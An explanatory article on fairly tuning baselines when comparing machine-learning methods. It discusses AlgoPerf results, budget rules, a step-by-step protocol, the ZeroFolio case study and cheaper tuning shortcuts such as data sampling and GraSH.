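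Tuning matters a lot when researchers reuse settings on a new kind of data. Word2vec's defaults were developed for language and worked badly for songs. Settings can transfer poorly even between two collections of English text. When Melis and colleagues applied LSTM settings tuned on Penn Treebank to Wikitext-2, the perplexity was 76.3, compared with 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2 itself. That 10.4-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three architectures on the same data. Defaults did well on the network benchmark, but it included BlogCatalog, on which node2vec's inventors had already tested their method.

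## How should a new method be compared with a tuned baseline?

"Better than a baseline" may mean that a method scores higher after both are tuned as far as possible, after both get limited tuning (such as 20 trials), or with default settings. Which of these matters depends on the user. A company that will run one model for years can pay for a long search, while a student with one GPU may only have time for the defaults.

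| Claim | Experiment | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Better at its best | Tune both methods until more trials stop helping | Stopping while one of them is still improving |
| Better at a stated budget | Give both the same budget and show the results for smaller budgets too | Reporting only the final score |
| Better at default settings | Fix the settings in advance and test on new datasets | Choosing the defaults on the test datasets |

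A method that is easy to tune can score higher than another with a small tuning budget and at default settings, but lower when both are at their best. In Ruffinelli's search, for example, ConvE had the highest median score on FB15K-237, but three other models had higher best scores.

### AlgoPerf's rules for tuned and self-tuning entries

AlgoPerf is a public benchmark for training algorithms. Every entry trains the same networks on the same hardware and is scored on how fast it reaches a target on each task. Most of the tasks don't involve embeddings, but the rules would suit any comparison of methods. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, set separate rules for externally tuned and self-tuning entries. Under the external-tuning rules, entrants submit a search space and the organisers run a fixed number of trials from it. Under the self-tuning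 rules, an entry must do any tuning itself, and the time this takes counts towards its running time.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition. Externally tuned entries got five trials per task, and only the fastest counted. The organisers repeated this search five times with different random seeds and took the median, so one lucky search couldn't decide the result. Self-tuning entries got a single trial in each repeat but three times as long to finish.

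The self-tuning winner was Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of AdamW that needs no schedule for lowering the learning rate. It was about 10 per cent faster than the tuned baseline on the tasks that both completed. Under the external-tuning rules, however, it would have come eighth, and the winner under those rules, Distributed Shampoo, was about 24 per cent faster than Schedule-Free AdamW on the seven tasks that both completed. Schedule-Free AdamW was therefore a good choice only for people who couldn't tune Shampoo with five trials.

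In a newer round, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues ran 100 configurations of four optimizers on nine tasks (*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, 2026). The scores below are the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better. When a run missed the target, they estimated the time from its learning curve and scored the run zero if the estimate was more than twice the limit.

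| Optimizer | Best settings for each task | Best single configuration for all tasks | Median configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 0 |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 0 |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Muon is the best of the four for someone who can tune it for each task, and NAdamW is slightly better for someone who needs one configuration for all tasks. DiLoCo alternates many small AdamW steps with an occasional larger one. Its best configuration scored lowest of the four, but it had the highest expected score for budgets of up to five trials because nearly all of its configurations worked reasonably well.

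DiLoCo's advantage may come partly from its search space, from which someone had already removed most of the bad values. The highest learning rate in its range was only 3.3 times the lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW and 1,000 times for Muon. The single-configuration scores are also biased upward for all four optimizers, because the researchers picked each configuration based on its results on the same nine tasks.

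Even in a fair test of defaults, a method can rank highly for reasons other than its new component. AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a long memory of past gradients to AdamW, came second among the 13 self-tuning entries. The entry was set to phase the memory in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the memory was hardly used. Kasimbeg and colleagues (2026) describe the entry as a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the memory came twelfth.

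### What counts as an equal budget?

Researchers can tune two methods with the same number of trials, the same computing time or the same human effort. Each choice favours a different kind of method.

The simplest rule is to give each method the same number of trials, which makes results easy to check. This rule favours methods that are slow to train, because a trial that takes a day counts the same as one that takes a minute. It also favours methods with few settings, because they need fewer trials to find good values.

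Comparing methods by computing time favours those that train quickly, and the result depends on the programming as well as the method. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, dividing one of Muon's calculations among the GPUs, instead of repeating it on each, raised its score from 0.383 to 0.423 with the same settings. The result also depends on how time is measured. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) points out that clock time includes delays from a slow or busy file system, while processor time leaves them out. A count of arithmetic operations doesn't reflect how well a method runs in parallel.

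Human effort is the hardest to equalise, since researchers rarely record it and usually know the new method best. In most papers, nobody involved wants the baseline to win. AlgoPerf reduces this problem by having entrants write the search space for their own algorithm, so each method has someone who wants it to do well.

Eimer's paper contains guidelines from COSEAL, a research network that studies how to choose and configure algorithms. The network recommends giving every method the same configuration budget and aiming for the best possible performance from each. These aims can conflict when one method has more settings than another.

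Suppose a simple method has two settings and takes one hour per trial, while a complex method has six settings and takes four hours per trial. A configuration is good only if every setting falls in the better half of its range, so the chance that a random trial finds a good one is (1/2)², or 1 in 4, for the simple method and (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, for the complex one. A good configuration scores 34 for the simple method and 36 for the complex one. All other configurations score 30.

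Thirty trials will almost certainly find a good configuration for the simple method. For the complex method, the probability is 1 − (63/64)³⁰, or 38 per cent, so its expected score is 30 + 6 × 0.38, or 32.3.

| Rule | Trials, simple | Trials, complex | Hours, simple | Hours, complex | Expected score, simple | Expected score, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trials each | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 34.0 | 32.3 |
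| 30 hours each | 30 | 7 | 30 | 28 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| 120 hours each | 120 | 30 | 120 | 120 | 34.0 | 32.3 |
| 95% chance of a good configuration | 11 | 191 | 11 | 764 | 33.8 | 35.7 |

The complex method outperforms the simple one when each uses its best hyperparameters, but it overtakes the simple method only after 70 trials, or 280 hours. If each method gets 30 trials, the simple method comes out ahead, even though the complex method uses four times as much computing time. That result correctly identifies which method to use with 30 trials, but not which is better with its best hyperparameters.

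Human effort that the table doesn't report could reverse the result. If the inventor of the complex method already knows which half of the range is better for each of four settings, a random trial succeeds 1 time in 4. Thirty trials are then plenty, and the complex method wins with 36.

The example assumes that all six settings matter equally, and they seldom do. If only two of them affected the score, the complex method would also succeed in 1 trial out of 4. Since researchers usually don't know in advance which settings matter, they can't work out a fair number of extra trials from the number of settings alone. They can instead run a longer search and report how the score rises with the number of trials.

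### A protocol for the comparison

1. Write down the claim before running anything. Eimer and colleagues warn against the hypothesis that "our method is better", because it doesn't say where, how or why. A testable version would be that the new method has a higher MRR than ComplEx on three named graphs after 100 trials each.

2. Run every method on the same data with the same evaluation code. This includes steps that look harmless. Recommendation researchers often remove users and items with fewer than five ratings, and Schnabel (2022), in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, found that removing items before users, or the reverse, changed the number of users left in one Amazon dataset by about 22,000. Removing one group can push members of the other below the limit, so Schnabel recommends repeating both steps until nothing more drops out.

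3. List all the settings of every method, including those that appear only in the code, such as word2vec's sampling exponent or the prompt of a text encoder. If a useful setting of the new method has a counterpart in the baseline, let the baseline use it too. The search space should contain the default values and the best published ones. If the best value turns out to lie at the edge of its range, widen the range and search again. Kadlec's best batch size for DistMult, for instance, was the largest one they tried.

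4. Choose one budget rule and apply it to every method. Preliminary experiments count as well. One of the pitfalls that Eimer and colleagues describe is a team that spends 80 per cent of its computing time on fine-tuning its own method and hardly any on the baselines.

5. Choose the settings by their scores on validation data, and keep the test data out of every decision. This applies to the number of epochs as well, since stopping at the epoch with the best test score is also tuning on the test data.

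6. Train the chosen configuration several times with different random seeds, and if possible on different splits of the data. Keep the hardware and software the same, because differences between machines only add noise. If the budget allows, repeat the search too, as AlgoPerf does.

7. Score these final models on the test data once. If the result is disappointing and leads to more tuning, the test data have become validation data, and the comparison needs a new test set.

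8. Report the score as a curve against the budget, for example as expected validation performance, and give the cost of one trial. Publish the search spaces and the scores of all trials, so that readers who prefer another budget rule can apply it themselves.

For recommendation models, Schnabel recommends at least 40 trials of Bayesian optimisation. The advice comes from an experiment that gave grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation 50 trials each, using twelve methods and ten datasets. Bayesian optimisation improved fastest, random search ended up with similar scores, and grid search did worst. Most methods achieved 90 to 95 per cent of their 50-trial gain within 40 Bayesian trials, but the experiment did not test how much more they would have gained beyond 50. Forty trials is therefore a sensible minimum for these models, but too few for a model like the LSTM that took Melis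 and colleagues about 1,500 trials to tune.

Another of Schnabel's experiments shows why one split of the data isn't enough. On MovieLens 1M, Schnabel compared ItemKNN with UserKNN, which recommends what similar users chose, and scored both by their hit rate among the first 50 suggestions.

| Split | ItemKNN | UserKNN |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.428 | 0.457 |
| B | 0.443 | 0.463 |
| C | 0.438 | 0.437 |
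| D | 0.452 | 0.446 |
| E | 0.434 | 0.440 |

On split A alone, UserKNN's lead is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Over all five splits, it wins three times and loses twice, and the confidence intervals of the two averages overlap. The test on split A accounted only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of users, not for the variation between splits, searches and training runs.

If the new method wins under this protocol, the result doesn't show which part of the method caused the win. Eimer and colleagues recommend ablation studies to find out, in which researchers switch off one component at a time. The reduced versions may need tuning again, for the same reason that a baseline does.

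### A new method against a tuned random forest

Szeider (2026), in *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings*, checked a new embedding method in much this way. Hard logic and planning problems often have many competing solvers, and the fastest solver varies by problem. Szeider's method, ZeroFolio, embeds the problem file as plain text using an existing text encoder. It then finds the ten nearest problems with known running times and picks the solver that did best on them, giving closer problems more weight.

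The baseline was a random forest that predicts the best solver from features designed by experts. With standard settings, it lost to ZeroFolio on 9 of 11 collections of problems. Szeider then tuned the forest separately for each collection with nested cross-validation, which splits the problems into ten parts and holds out each part in turn for testing. Szeider chose the forest's settings by cross-validation within the other nine parts, so the held-out part did not influence them. All the forest's scores are averages over ten random seeds.

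The table gives some of the results in seconds, where lower is better. If the chosen solver fails to finish a problem, that problem counts as ten times the time limit.

| Collection | Forest, standard | Forest, tuned | ZeroFolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT12-ALL | 956 | 952 | 1,158 |
| MIP-2016 | 2,860 | 2,214 | 2,516 |
| QBF-2016 | 2,494 | 2,509 | 2,124 |
| ASP-POTASSCO | 784 | 796 | 570 |
| GRAPHS-2015 | 31,028 | 31,339 | 26,385 |

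ZeroFolio still won on 8 of the 11 collections after the forest was tuned. Tuning reversed the result only on MIP-2016. It changed the forest's score by less than 4 per cent on every other collection, and made it slightly worse on six collections. ZeroFolio also wins on eight collections when compared with the better of the tuned and untuned forests on each. The MIP-2016 result is uncertain in either direction, because the collection has only 218 problems and ZeroFolio's score there had a standard deviation of 660 seconds across seeds.

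The comparison favoured the baseline, since Szeider tuned the forest for each collection and used one configuration of ZeroFolio throughout. That configuration came from preliminary experiments on SAT12-ALL, one of the 11 collections, but ZeroFolio lost there anyway. Tuning covered three of the forest's settings and left the number of trees at 100. AutoFolio, a stronger baseline that configures itself for each collection, is ahead of ZeroFolio on all three collections for which it has published scores, although the test conditions weren't identical. The experiment therefore shows that ZeroFolio's lead doesn't come from an untuned forest, but not that ZeroFolio is the best way to choose solvers.

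### When a full search costs too much

Tuning every method this way takes a lot of compute. Two methods on three datasets, with 40 trials and five final runs each, take 270 training runs. In the first AlgoPerf competition, scoring one externally tuned entry took about 3,500 hours on average on a machine with eight GPUs. Few academic teams have the compute to do that for every baseline, and a rule that only large companies can follow would leave most comparisons as they are. Several kinds of tuning need less compute, but each fails under certain conditions.

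#### Tuning on a sample of the data

In *Tuning Word2vec for Large Scale Recommendation Systems*, Chamberlain, Rossi and colleagues (2020) searched for word2vec settings on a tenth of the listening sessions, purchases or clicks in each of six datasets, then used those settings to train on all the data. They limited each trial to the time a run with the default settings would take. The table gives HR@10 on the full data, as a percentage.

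| Dataset | Default settings | Tuned on all the data | Tuned on a 10% sample | Gain from the sample search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30Music | 3.50 | 12.92 | 12.53 | 258% |
| Deezer | 4.53 | 8.35 | 8.86 | 96% |
| Shop | 20.23 | 26.73 | 22.69 | 12% |
| News clicks | 3.20 | 15.83 | 7.50 | 134% |
| Twitter follows | 10.47 | 14.61 | 13.01 | 24% |
| Twitter retweets | 4.45 | 4.74 | 5.51 | 24% |

Tuning on the sample improved on the defaults by 91 per cent on average, compared with 138 per cent for tuning on all the data under the same time limit. Without a time limit the gain was 221 per cent, but those runs needed around 100 epochs. The 91 per cent owes a lot to 30Music, and three of the six gains are below 25 per cent. (The default scores for music are much lower than those of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, probably because Chamberlain's team didn't count a repeat of the same song as a correct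 prediction.)

Chamberlain and colleagues used 0.05 per cent of the data to tune the model behind Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow. In a live test, users followed the suggested accounts 14.8 per cent more often with the tuned settings than with the default ones.

Searching for hyperparameters on a sample achieved little of the possible gain on the shop data and the news clicks. Chamberlain and colleagues attribute this to the very uneven lengths of the sequences. The longest customer history has 7,983 purchases in the full shop data but only 1,639 in the sample, so the sample misses some of the customers who supply the most training pairs.

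The sample also sometimes picked the wrong method, which is a more serious failure for comparisons. Word2vec can use skip-gram or a faster alternative called CBOW, which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. On the Deezer, news-click and Twitter-follow data, CBOW beat skip-gram on the sample but lost to it on the full data. A sample can be large enough for choosing each method's settings but too small for choosing between methods. Chamberlain and colleagues advise training each method's best configuration on the full data before deciding.

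#### Tuning on parts of a large knowledge graph

Sampling is harder for a knowledge graph because a random tenth of the triples leaves most entities with hardly any facts. To compare ways of shrinking a graph, Kochsiek and colleagues trained 30 configurations on the full graph and checked whether they ranked in the same order on the smaller version. Random triples and random walks did poorly. The best method was the k-core, which keeps the largest part of the graph in which every entity appears in at least k triples.

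GraSH searches for hyperparameters in three rounds, combining k-cores with shorter training. It trains 64 configurations with 1/64 of the compute of a full run each, then the best 16 with 1/16, then the best 4 with 1/4. Each round therefore uses as much compute as one full run, and the winner then needs a full run. The number of negatives has to shrink with the graph. If the graph had a tenth of the entities but the same number of negatives, each entity would appear as a negative ten times as often, and the search would favour settings that don't suit the full graph.

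The savings matter most on Freebase, which has 86 million entities and where one epoch of ComplEx can take 50 minutes on four GPUs. GraSH found settings for RotatE that raised its MRR on Freebase from a previous best of 0.567 to 0.613. With GraSH, ComplEx first scored 0.594, below its previous best of 0.612. It reached 0.678 after Kochsiek's team lengthened the vectors to 512 dimensions, so part of the ComplEx record comes from longer vectors.

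The shortcut becomes unreliable when the trial runs are too small. On Wikidata5M, a graph with 4.6 million entities, cutting training to less than a tenth of the usual epochs made the ranking of configurations much less reliable. On the smaller YAGO3-10, using very small subgraphs gave ComplEx an MRR of 0.463, while shorter training on the whole graph gave 0.536. Using one round instead of three lowered the subgraph result further, to 0.427. Copying settings from a small benchmark graph or from another model takes even less computation, but Kochsiek and colleagues cite earlier studies, including Ruffinelli's, as evidence that good settings generally don't transfer this way.

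A k-core also drops rare entities first. This could mislead a search for the penalty on large vectors, since the best penalty depends on how often an entity appears. The experiments didn't test this effect separately.

#### Learning the penalties during training

Some settings can be learned while the model trains, without separate trials. Bamler and colleagues did this with a separate penalty for every entity and relation in a knowledge graph, which meant more than 16,000 penalties in their largest experiments. A grid search over only two values for each would require more than 2^16,000 trials.

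Training can't treat penalties as ordinary parameters. In the usual loss, a penalty λ multiplies the squared length of a vector, so lowering λ always lowers the loss, and training would set it to zero. A probabilistic version of the model removes that problem, but λ can then grow until the vector shrinks to zero. Without the variance in Bamler's formula, 1/λ would equal the squared estimate, so an estimate of 0.1 would give a λ of 100. That penalty would shrink the estimate, which would raise λ again, and the cycle would repeat. With a variance of 0.04, λ can never exceed 25. Bamler's method therefore tracks each entry's uncertainty and alternates between two updates, one for the vectors and their uncertainties and one for the penalties.

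The method adds little computation, but it sets only the penalties. Researchers still have to search for the learning rate, batch size, vector size and loss function. The method also starts from an already trained model, so poor choices for those other settings can carry over. If researchers use learned penalties only with the new method they are testing, they give it another advantage over the baseline.

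#### Reusing settings at other vector sizes

A study that compares several vector sizes would need much less computation if one hyperparameter search could serve them all. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) tuned five network embedding methods at 128 dimensions and used the same settings for sizes from 4 to 4,096. To check this shortcut, they tuned again at each size on a network of 2,405 Wikipedia pages.

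Tuning again brought no systematic improvement. The best settings for node2vec changed at each of the other embedding sizes, but its accuracy hardly changed, presumably because many configurations were about equally good. For GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, tuning raised accuracy only from 60.2 to 61.7 per cent at an embedding size of 2,048. At 4,096, accuracy fell to 20.4 per cent with the old settings and 16.4 per cent with the new ones, about as good as always guessing the most common category.

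This is encouraging for node2vec, whose search covered 81 combinations of settings, but it is weak evidence for the other methods. The GraphSAGE search varied only the number of layers and kept the learning rate fixed, so it couldn't show whether a different rate would have prevented the collapse. For VERSE, which had larger differences at some sizes, several configurations failed to run with embeddings longer than 256 numbers. Schumacher and colleagues accept that their results at extreme sizes may partly reflect unsuitable settings. None of the searches varied a penalty on large values in the vectors, a setting that Rendle and colleagues warn against carrying over from short vectors to long ones.
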